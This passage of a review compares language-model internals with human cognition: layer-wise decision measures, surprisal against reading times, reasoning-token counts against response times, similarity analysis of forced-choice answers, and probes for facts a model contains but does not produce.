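The "change of mind" measures how far the model moves away from the wrong answer. If $m$ is the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$ in any layer, then

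$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

The table applies both formulas to an invented model with six layers.

| Course of the prediction | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_5$ | $\Delta_6$ | CoM | TTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer leads throughout | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
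| Wrong answer leads, then correct one | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong answer's lead shrinks | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Wrong answer's lead grows | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3.5 | −4 | 0 | 6 |

A change-of-mind value of 0 can therefore mean either that the correct answer always led or that the wrong answer never weakened relative to it. Researchers need both measures and the final answer to tell these cases apart.

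Hu and colleagues applied the measures to 18 language models on five kinds of text task. They also tested two vision models on object recognition, using simpler measures because the images had no paired wrong answer.

| Task | Items | Example of a tempting wrong answer | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | 62 countries and states | Chicago for Illinois | 56, on 42 items |
| Choosing between two cities | The same 62 | Chicago for Illinois | 41, on 42 items |
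| Categorising animals | 19 animals | "Fish" for a whale | 108 |
| Identifying gender from a cue | 40 professions | "Man" for a carpenter who is a grandmother | None |
| Judging syllogisms | 192 arguments | "Valid" for a believable but invalid conclusion | From an earlier study |
| Recognising objects | 17 sets of distorted images | None | From an earlier study |

Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer than for items without one. In the gender and syllogism tasks, however, the shift from the tempting answer to the correct one did not follow this pattern. On the recall task, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the tempting city in all layers, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, always favoured the capital.

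These averages could reflect word frequency rather than a model first retrieving one fact and then correcting it. Chicago is a more common word than Springfield in most text, whereas in the comparison items the capital is often the more famous city, as with Paris and Marseilles. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that predictions from early layers resemble those from a simple table of how often one word follows another. If early layers favour whichever city more often follows "is", Chicago would lead at first even if the model stored no association between Chicago and being a capital. Testing pairs of cities matched on frequency would distinguish the two explanations.

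### Do the layers add to the final probabilities?

On a difficult question, a model may both settle on an answer in a late layer and make an uncertain final prediction. If so, measures from the layers might not predict human difficulty any better than the output alone. Hu and colleagues therefore compared two regressions for each human measure. The baseline used four quantities from the final layer: the entropy of the prediction, the rank of the correct answer, its log probability and its lead over the wrong answer. The fuller regression added one measure that summarised all the layers, such as the time to decision.

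The researchers also predicted behaviour other than response time. In the recall task, they recorded every keystroke, including how often people pressed backspace. In the animal task, they used recordings of the cursor's path, which may bend towards "fish" before a person clicks on "mammal".

Hu and colleagues compared the regressions using a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well each accounts for the data after allowing for its complexity. Many of the fuller regressions did better than the baseline for time to decision, change of mind and other measures, such as entropy summed over all layers. The result also held for the vision models and when the baseline came from a middle layer. Many other combinations explained almost none of the variation between items, and they give no single figure for the overall improvement.

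The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. The text tasks have about 4,000 combinations of 14 layer-based measures, 16 human measures and 18 language models, so some improvements would appear by chance. The regressions for capitals and animals also allow for differences between people but not between items. In the recall task, 56 people gave up to 2,352 answers, but each model has only 42 values for time to decision, one per item. Treating the answers as independent evidence about the items probably makes the improvement look more certain than it is.

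Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models explained more of the variation in human accuracy and response time when people chose between cities or judged syllogisms, but less when they categorised animals. The animal task is the most relevant to how people organise categories, but it had only 19 items.

### Surprisal and reading times

Reading provides far more data than questions about capitals, because researchers can time every word. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, people constantly predict what comes next and need longer for words they did not expect. In its usual form, the time spent on a word is

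$$T = a + b \, s$$

where $s$ is the word's surprisal. If $b$ were 3 ms per bit, for example, people would spend 9 ms longer on a word with probability 1/64 than on one with probability 1/8. Researchers can't observe what people expect, so they estimate surprisal from a language model.

Larger models predict text better, but their surprisal often predicts reading times worse than that of smaller models such as GPT-2. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because researchers had looked only at the last layer. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 models, and compared it with 15 sets of human data.

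The data included four main measures. Gaze duration is how long the eyes rest on a word before they first leave it. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose between two possible next words. The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears.

For each layer, Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted one regression with the word's surprisal and one without it. Both included the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, and the surprisal of those two words. The gain in log-likelihood from adding the word's own surprisal measures how well the layer fits the human data. The table gives average gains with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000, for texts with more than one human measure. Only values in the same row are comparable.

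| Text and human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| UCL sentences, gaze | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| Filler sentences, gaze | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
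| Filler sentences, Maze | 4.7 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 35.9 | 83.2 |

The two rows for Natural Stories are the clearest evidence that different layers fit different measures, because both use the same text. Early layers fit self-paced reading best, and the last layers fit the Maze task best. Across all the data, the best-fitting layers were earlier for gaze and self-paced reading than for the N400 and the Maze task. This was also true when Kuribayashi and colleagues looked only at words at the end of a sentence or clause.

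The pattern has exceptions. For the filler sentences, even gaze fits the last layers best. For the UCL sentences, the first fifth of the layers fits the N400 best under the logit lens, but under the tuned lens the fit is 11.3 there and 37.1 in the last fifth. A conclusion about which layers resemble the brain's response would therefore depend on the lens. In further tests with other eye-movement measures and a later brain response, Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm that slower human responses correspond to later layers.

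Their results largely resolve the puzzle about model size. In the five reading datasets where the change was greatest, about 80 per cent of a large model's internal layers typically fitted the data better than the best last layer of any model in the same family. The fit improved most for long and rare words, which the last layers of large models often predict better than people do.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

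*Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) tests sentences that people tend to misread at first, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Readers usually take "fed" as the main verb and slow down at "remained", where they discover that somebody fed the lamb to the girl. They have less trouble with "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm".

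The data came from more than 2,000 people who read 120 pairs of sentences with five such constructions. For each layer of 19 models, the researchers used the layer's surprisal to estimate how many milliseconds readers would slow down. Early layers predicted almost no slowing because they assigned nearly the same surprisal to "remained" in both versions. Later layers came closer, but every layer of every model predicted less slowing than people showed.

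A second analysis measured how well each layer fitted the reading times around the critical word. In Pythia 12B, the fit improved with depth for the ambiguous sentences with "fed" (a correlation of 0.88 between depth and fit) and worsened with depth for their unambiguous versions (−0.83). The layer that best matches human reading therefore depends on the type of sentence. The 2026 paper suggests that people usually make shallow predictions as they read and use more context when a sentence becomes difficult.

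If this is right, a large difference between early and late predictions should mark a difficult word. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the whole next-word distribution changes between the first and last layers. This measure improved predictions of reading times in most conditions, but it predicted less than 10 ms of slowing at ambiguous words and was no more useful there than elsewhere. They also point out that people's reanalysis of a sentence seems to be a special process that starts when something goes wrong, whereas a transformer applies the same operations to every word.

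### Hidden states and word counts

Surprisal reduces everything in a hidden state to one number, so it may leave out information that would help to predict reading times. Tsipidi and colleagues compared the two by fitting linear regressions to eye-tracking data in five languages, using either surprisal or all 2,048 numbers of a hidden state from the multilingual model mGPT. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error, in squared milliseconds, compared with a baseline that used neither. A negative value means the predictions were worse than the baseline's.

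| Text | Gaze, surprisal | Gaze, best hidden layer | Total reading time, surprisal | Total reading time, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Provo) | 40.0 | 57.2 | 290.6 | 198.1 |
| English (MECO) | 51.0 | 139.9 | 605.1 | 914.9 |
| Greek (MECO) | 275.8 | 158.9 | 1,079.7 | 914.5 |
| Hebrew (MECO) | 51.0 | 21.0 | 621.8 | 1,431.5 |
| Russian (MECO) | 88.7 | 3.6 | 619.7 | 438.4 |
| Turkish (MECO) | 186.9 | −14.1 | 1,642.9 | 973.5 |

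Hidden states from early layers predicted gaze duration better than surprisal did in English, but worse in the other four languages. The better predictor also varied for total reading time, which includes any return to a word. The comparison slightly favours hidden states because each of their values comes from the best of 24 layers.

Hidden states usually predicted reading times best in the early layers, but surprisal calculated from hidden states with the logit lens usually predicted them best near the final layer. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that information useful for predicting reading times may be easier to extract from a hidden state in some layers than in others. An early hidden state is also still close to the vector that the model looked up for the word, so a regression may learn which kinds of word people read slowly without capturing any process of reading. A good fit at layer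 2 is therefore evidence that the layer contains information useful for predicting reading times, but not that it corresponds to an early stage of human reading.

Surprisal calculated from counts of word sequences, a much simpler predictor, also predicts reading times well. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) took these counts from six large collections of text and compared the resulting surprisal with reading times for 2,449 words from the English Provo texts. Surprisal based on single words and word pairs generally had the highest correlations with reading time, and the correlation fell with each additional word of context.

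They then followed ten Pythia models through training. The correlation between a model's surprisal and human reading times rose early in training and later fell. In almost all cases it was highest when the model's predictions were closest to those from word counts. This comparison can't prove that the similarity to word counts caused the better fit, but Michaelov and Levy give an independent reason to expect it. Readers' eyes usually leave a word within 250 ms, and readers must begin preparing that movement even earlier, so they may not have time to combine the word with everything that came before.

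Early layers may fit gaze durations because people and models both depend on simple word statistics. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' 2025 data, the similarity between a layer's surprisal and that of a word-pair model fell steadily with depth (correlation −0.92). They relate this to the limits of human working memory. Word-pair counts contain no categories or hierarchy, so a match between a layer and reading times is weak evidence that people and models organise knowledge in the same way.

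### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

A model's layers limit how much it can compute for one token, but a model that reasons in text can compute more by writing more tokens, up to the limit in its settings. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the number of reasoning tokens with human response times on seven reasoning tasks. Arthur (2026) reports in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* that they found DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens both on the problems and on the tasks that took people longer, and that five other open-weight models gave similar results.

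A correlation across tasks is less informative than one across problems within a task. If one task consists of short sums and another of long puzzles, almost any system that can solve both will need more steps for the puzzles. Even within a task, a model may have learned that problems of a certain form are hard and write more about them than it needs to.

Arthur therefore chose abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the correct answer, but the form of the problem doesn't indicate this or how hard the problem is.

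The experiment used 160 such problems and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Longer problems took longer to read, and length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. Arthur removed its influence with a partial correlation. If $x$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $y$ the response time and $z$ the length of the problem, all as logarithms, then

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz} \, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

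Suppose that tokens correlate with response times at 0.50 and with length at 0.40, and that length correlates with response times at 0.67. The partial correlation between tokens and response times, controlling for length, is then 0.34, so about a third of the original correlation came from length.

| Model | Partial correlation with human response time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
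| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 |

All eight correlations were statistically significant. The highest corresponds to about 30 per cent of the variation that remains after controlling for length, and the lowest to 4 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 is the only one of the eight models not trained to reason, and Arthur asked it to think step by step. Its correlation was lower than R1's, but the difference was not significant, so the results don't show that training a model to reason makes its effort more like people's.

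These figures come from one answer per problem, with the model always choosing its most probable token. Arthur also ran three models repeatedly with random sampling and averaged the number of tokens for each problem. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B over 25 runs and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The increase for R1 was small and not significant. Averaging removes some of the chance variation in reasoning length, just as averaging over many people makes response times more reliable. Studies that count tokens from only one run may therefore underestimate the correlation.

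The same problems were also hard for both people and models. People answered 82.5 per cent of the problems correctly when R1 was right, but only 47.8 per cent when it was wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models reason about the problems rather than simply memorising the answers. But with two options, 47.8 per cent is slightly below chance. On many of those problems, the explanation marked wrong may be about as good as the one marked correct, which would make people hesitate and models write more regardless of their knowledge.

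The length of the reasoning is weak evidence about its content. Arthur cites work in which meaningless filler tokens helped models as much as written reasoning on some tasks, and work suggesting that written reasoning may not match the computation behind an answer. The number of tokens also depends on training and settings. If a setting doubled the number of tokens $N$ on every problem, every logarithm would rise by $\log 2$, because $\log 2N = \log 2 + \log N$, and the correlation would not change, but a setting that shortened only the longest reasoning could change it.

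### Shared difficulty without shared organisation

Either measure could correlate with human response times even if the model and people organise knowledge differently. For example, a person who multiplies on paper and a program that multiplies by repeated addition both take longer with larger numbers. Their times would correlate over many problems, but the person uses a memorised multiplication table while the program stores no products.

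Suppose that both people's response times and a model's token counts have a correlation of 0.75 with the difficulty of the items, and otherwise have nothing in common. The correlation between response times and token counts would then be

$$0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$$

which is as high as any in Arthur's results. The same calculation applies to the settling layer. Rare words, obscure facts, misleading alternatives and unclear questions could all make an item difficult for people and models with very different stores of knowledge.

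Arthur controlled for length, and Hu and colleagues controlled for the model's final probabilities, but other kinds of difficulty remain. The settling layer also cannot be used to infer which other facts are stored near the answer. Hu and colleagues claim only that similar properties of an item may make it easy or hard for both people and models. They do not match particular layers to particular moments in human thought. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) say that connecting layers to time would require a further theory. Arthur likewise describes the correlation with reasoning tokens as an observed regularity that may come from similar constraints, not as a claim about mechanism.

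### Evidence that would go further

Better evidence would come from items that are equally difficult in general but should differ if knowledge is organised in a particular way. Researchers could teach people and a model the same invented facts, as Murphy and colleagues did with people.

In a hierarchical version, participants would learn that all bliks are wugs, that all wugs are daxes, that bliks hum and that daxes glow. In a flat version, they would learn directly that bliks hum and bliks glow, with other facts added so that each name and property occurs equally often. Both groups would then be asked whether bliks hum and whether bliks glow. If people or models answer by moving up a hierarchy, the second question should take longer than the first only in the hierarchical version. The numbers below are invented.

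| Measure | Hierarchical: hum | Hierarchical: glow | Flat: hum | Flat: glow | Extra cost of the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human response time (ms) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Reasoning tokens | 80 | 140 | 80 | 85 | 55 |

The extra reasoning is the difference in reasoning tokens between the questions in the hierarchical version, minus the same difference in the flat version. This subtraction cancels the effects of the questions' wording and any general difficulty of the word "glow". Researchers would need many such sets of facts, several runs of the model for each question and a check that accuracy is similar in both versions. For a model that answers directly, they could use the time to decision instead of reasoning tokens.

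If the model used more layers or longer reasoning where people take longer to respond, that would be stronger evidence than a correlation across miscellaneous problems, because the hierarchy predicts where these increases should occur. The model would have to learn the facts through further training. If they were in the prompt, its attention blocks could copy them directly, as they can with a prime.

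## Outputs compared with hidden states

Researchers can check conclusions drawn from an open-weight model's outputs by examining its hidden states, and they have done so for word meanings and facts. Psychologists who study response times can't look directly at how a person's memory is arranged to check their conclusions.

### Comparing two sets of similarities

Researchers can't compare a model's hidden states with its answers number by number, because the numbers mean different things. A hidden state may consist of 4,096 numbers, while a table of the model's answers has a column for each possible answer. Researchers can instead use representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008. They calculate how similar each pair of items is in the hidden states, do the same for the same pairs in the answers, and correlate the two lists of similarities.

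Four words form six pairs. The similarities below are invented.

| Pair | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| robin, canary | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| robin, penguin | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| canary, penguin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| robin, hammer | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| canary, hammer | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| penguin, hammer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two similarities for pair $i$, the correlation is

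$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}} = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.535 \times 0.193}} \approx 0.78$$

This correlation is high because both columns separate the birds from the hammer, even though the three pairs of birds are in opposite orders in the two columns. A high correlation therefore shows that two spaces share their broad divisions, but the arrangement within a category may still differ. For example, penguins may be at the edge of the birds in one space but not in the other.

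### Forced choice and free association

Schiekiera and colleagues used this method to find out how much a model's answers reveal about its hidden-state geometry, the pattern of similarities between its hidden states. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials.

Each model did two tasks that psychologists use with people. In forced choice, the model received a cue word and 16 other nouns, and picked the two most similar or closely related to the cue. The researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists, so every noun appeared with every cue exactly once and each cue received 626 picks. In free association, the model received only the cue and wrote five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue with random sampling, which gave 630 responses, about as many as in forced choice.

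Each task produces a table of how often the model gave each response to each cue, with cues as rows and responses as columns. The researchers converted the counts to pointwise mutual information and set negative values to zero, which reduces the influence of words that the model gives for almost every cue. They then measured the similarity of two cues by the cosine between their rows. "Dog" and "wolf" can therefore be similar even if the model never picks one in response to the other, as long as it picks the same words for both.

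The researchers obtained hidden states by placing each noun in a prompt and reading the vector at that noun in every layer. Before computing cosine similarities, they subtracted the average vector of all the nouns, because hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, which would make every cosine high. They then correlated the two kinds of similarity over 500,000 of the 12.5 million possible noun pairs.

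They made the same comparison with three other sources of similarity: FastText (word vectors trained on web text), BERT, and the average hidden-state similarity across the other seven models. The table gives mean correlations over all models, layers and prompts.

| Source of similarity | Mean correlation with the model's hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
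| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice did more than twice as well as FastText, although it used only the words in the model's answers, not their probabilities. This is an empirical finding about these trained models. Theory does not guarantee it, because even exact probabilities do not determine cosine similarity.

Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choice recovers roughly 58 per cent of the other models' alignment with the target model (a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.74). Squared correlations, which measure shared variance, are 0.18 for forced choice and 0.55 for the other models, so by this measure forced choice recovers only about a third.

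Agreement was also weaker for close neighbours. For each noun, the researchers compared its five nearest neighbours in the hidden states with its five nearest neighbours according to the answers. On average, 20 per cent matched for forced choice and 18 per cent for free association, compared with about half for the other models' hidden states. Chance would give about 0.1 per cent, so the answers clearly contain information about close neighbours. But the two tasks scored similarly here, so the large advantage of forced choice over free association must come mainly from broader structure.

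### Why forced choice reveals more

In free association, a model gave an average of about 22 different words per cue, out of about 18,600 different responses across all cues. Two unrelated cues such as "canary" and "mortgage" will often have no responses in common, so their similarity is exactly zero. The similarity of "canary" and "hammer" may also be zero, in which case free association can't show which pair is further apart. Most of the 12.5 million pairs are unrelated words.

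In forced choice, the model must pick two words from every list of 16, even if none has much to do with the cue. Each cue therefore gets up to 626 selected words out of 4,999. Two cues would share about 78 of them if the model chose at random, so overlaps above or below that level can reveal weak relations.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to this difference in density, and one of their other tests supports that explanation. They compressed each table to a few hundred dimensions, which lets cues count as similar when their responses are related but not identical. This improved the results for free association but hardly changed those for forced choice.

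The instructions may also have contributed. The forced-choice prompt asked for words that were similar or closely related to the cue, while the free-association prompt asked for associations and gave "bark" and "leash" as examples for "dog". If hidden states reflect similarity of meaning more than association, the forced-choice wording would match them better regardless of density. Giving both tasks the same instructions would separate the two explanations.

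The advantage was about 0.30 for abstract nouns, such as words for thoughts and feelings, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for food, plants and animals. The correlation between forced choice and the hidden states also rose with word frequency, from 0.37 for the least frequent third of the nouns to 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most frequent third. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to more reliable answers about common words. A researcher who found a clearer structure among common birds than among rare ones would have to allow for the effect of word frequency.

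### How the prompt changes the hidden states

A noun's hidden state depends on the words before it, so the result also depends on the prompt containing the noun. The researchers compared four ways of obtaining the hidden states.

| Text around the noun | Mean correlation with forced choice | Mean correlation with free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences from the web, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
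| A question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| The free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The hidden states matched the answers best when the noun appeared in the instructions for one of the tasks, and less well when it appeared in sentences from the web. It made no difference which task's instructions the researchers used. The correlations with FastText, BERT and the other models were also lower for the web sentences, probably because these sentences mix different topics and senses of a word, such as river banks and savings banks, while in a fixed prompt only the noun changes.

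The prompt also changed which layers matched best. With the three fixed prompts, the correlation with forced choice peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the model (around layer 10 of 32). With the web sentences, it peaked at about 72 per cent (around layer 23). Whether a model appears to keep word meanings in its early layers therefore depends on the prompt. The highest average correlation for a single model and prompt was 0.55, for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions, and the lowest was 0.08, for Qwen2.5-7B with the web sentences. Claims about the structure of a model's representations should specify the layer and the prompt.

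### What a model's own answers add

Because other models' hidden states match so well, forced choice may reveal only what all language models have in common. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts the hidden-state similarity of two nouns. They fitted it on pairs from 4,000 of the nouns and tested it on pairs from the remaining 1,000.

With FastText, BERT and the other models as predictors, the regression explained 56.9 per cent of the variance on average. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised the average to 58.7 per cent, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. The paper reports gains of 2.2 points from adding forced choice and 0.2 from adding free association, which don't quite match that difference.

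The small gain from forced choice fell to 0.4 points when the average hidden state was not subtracted, although it was still positive for every model. In a few cases the answers helped much more, as with Gemma-2-9B and the web sentences, where they added 15.9 points.

These results suggest that a person who sees only a model's answers can recover a fair part of its hidden-state geometry, which is encouraging for research on closed models. But most of what can be recovered is common to all eight models, so averaging the hidden states of open models would predict a closed model's geometry better than asking it millions of questions. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones, which outsiders cannot check. The eight models were similar in size and design, which probably made their hidden states easier to predict from one another.

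The forced-choice answers differ greatly between models. A classifier given one noun's similarities to up to 1,000 other nouns correctly identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96 per cent of the time. For free association, accuracy was 58.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. But little of what was distinctive about a model's answers helped to predict its hidden states. Some of the differences may come from biases unrelated to meaning, such as choosing words near the start of a list more often.

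The whole study is correlational, so it can't show that a model uses these similarities when it answers.

### Facts that a model contains but does not produce

The similarity of nouns concerns how a model arranges information. Researchers have also asked whether a model contains an individual fact at all, such as who wrote a certain book. A model that gives the wrong answer may still contain the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this hidden knowledge and proposes a way to measure it.

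They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Let $S(q,a)$ be any score that uses the model to judge answer $a$ to question $q$. If $A$ is the set of correct answers and $B$ the set of plausible incorrect ones, the model's knowledge according to that score is

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. $K$ is therefore the share of pairs in the right order. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher $K$ than every score based on its outputs.

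Gekhman and colleagues compared four scores.

- P(answer) is the probability that the model generates the whole answer.
- Length-normalised P is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.
- P(True) comes from showing the model the question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the reply that means "correct", as opposed to "incorrect".
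- The probe reads the hidden state $h$ after the model has processed the question and the answer. It calculates $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled answers.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers. The questions asked who is married to a person, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and a different language model marked them right or wrong. If the samples didn't include the reference answer, which happened for 64 per cent of the questions, the researchers added it to them.

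The probe gave the highest $K$ for every model and question type. Its advantage over the best output-based score averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. These are relative differences, so an increase in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 per cent. P(True) was the best output-based score in every case, which means the models could often identify correct answers they were unlikely to produce.

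One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma's scores for six answers were as follows.

| Answer | Correct | P(answer) | Length-normalised P | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
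| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers form eight pairs. The model would usually answer "BMW", and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe scored both correct answers above all the incorrect ones. This counts as perfect knowledge because the measure only requires the correct answer to score higher in every pair. All the probe's scores were below 0.5, so it would have rejected every answer if used to classify them as right or wrong.

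The model did sometimes answer "Volvo" to the Volvo question. In more extreme cases, which made up 9 per cent of the questions, the model did not produce the reference answer once, although the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. Someone who could read only the model's answers would have concluded that the model did not contain the fact.

Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Gemma improved least, from 22.7 to 23.7 per cent, despite having the largest gap between the probe and the output-based scores. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's answers could improve. When the researchers made sure the reference answer was among the options, average accuracy reached 32.0 per cent.

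### What the probe learns from its training

The probe had one advantage in this comparison because it was trained on a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 2,000 questions, while the output-based scores involved no training. From this training, the probe might have learned the facts, or the features that correct answers in this dataset tend to share.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data so that the probe couldn't memorise the test answers. For the same reason, they made sure that no couple in the questions about marriage appeared in both sets with the roles reversed. Halving the training data made little difference. The researchers also checked 1,080 of the automatic labels by hand and estimated that more than 99 per cent of all labels were correct.

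A probe might also learn to detect whether a model is familiar with the topic of a question. It could then do well on a mixture of easy and hard questions without telling right answers from wrong ones. Detecting familiarity would not raise $K$, which compares only answers to the same question. The researchers still tried to discourage the probe from learning it by training only on questions that the model normally answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer that the model had also generated. They did not test whether training on other questions would have caused the problem.

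With this choice, the correct answer in each training pair was also the one the model preferred, so the probe could have learned to recognise whatever answer the model prefers. If it had, it would have put "BMW" first in the Volvo example, and it would not have favoured answers that the model never produced. Learned preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

The models' own answers are a better test of probes than the material in many earlier studies. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) notes that researchers had mainly tested probes on artificial true and false statements, which a probe may be able to tell apart by how plausible they sound.

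Success with such probes may depend on the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, rather than whether the answer is true. A wrong answer based on a strong association can involve almost the same internal steps as a right one. "BMW" as the maker of the B58 looks like an error of this kind. The probe handled it correctly, but one example doesn't show how often it would.

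### Answers that are already in the logits

A probe can also appear to find hidden knowledge because the researcher looks at the model's final choice and ignores its logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion in one detail. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

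A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions well, even for forms of argument absent from its training data. Its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.5 for chance. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one.

Without any probe, the difference between the logits of "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The logit of "YES" was higher for every conclusion, but generally by a wider margin for valid ones. If the margin were 6 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the model would answer "YES" to both, although a threshold of 5 instead of 0 would separate them. Correcting the threshold raised the model's accuracy to 81 per cent, and four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.980 for the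 logits and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe improved very little on the logits.

A wrong threshold can't explain the results for facts, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. P(True) is the same kind of measure as the difference between "YES" and "NO", yet the probe ranked answers better than P(True) in all twelve comparisons. A probe added little to the logits in the study of logic but more in the study of obscure facts. The two studies also used different models and measures, so neither result refutes the other.

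Villuri and colleagues raise a more serious objection to studies in which models write their own answers. They found that, in this setting, ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. Gekhman and colleagues did not make this comparison. Text features probably help less when every option is a name of the same type, but measuring how much less would require a test on the same questions.

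*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained probes to pick the right option and found that they consistently did better than the models' own answers, especially after the middle layers. If a model favours the letter A, part of this advantage may come from the probe not having that bias. It would be fairer to compare the probe with the model's logits, corrected for option order, than with its final choice.

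*LUMOS* (2026) criticises both approaches because researchers rarely check what was in a model's training data. Without that information, they can't tell whether the model stored a fact but failed to produce it or was never trained on it.

### Encoding and recall

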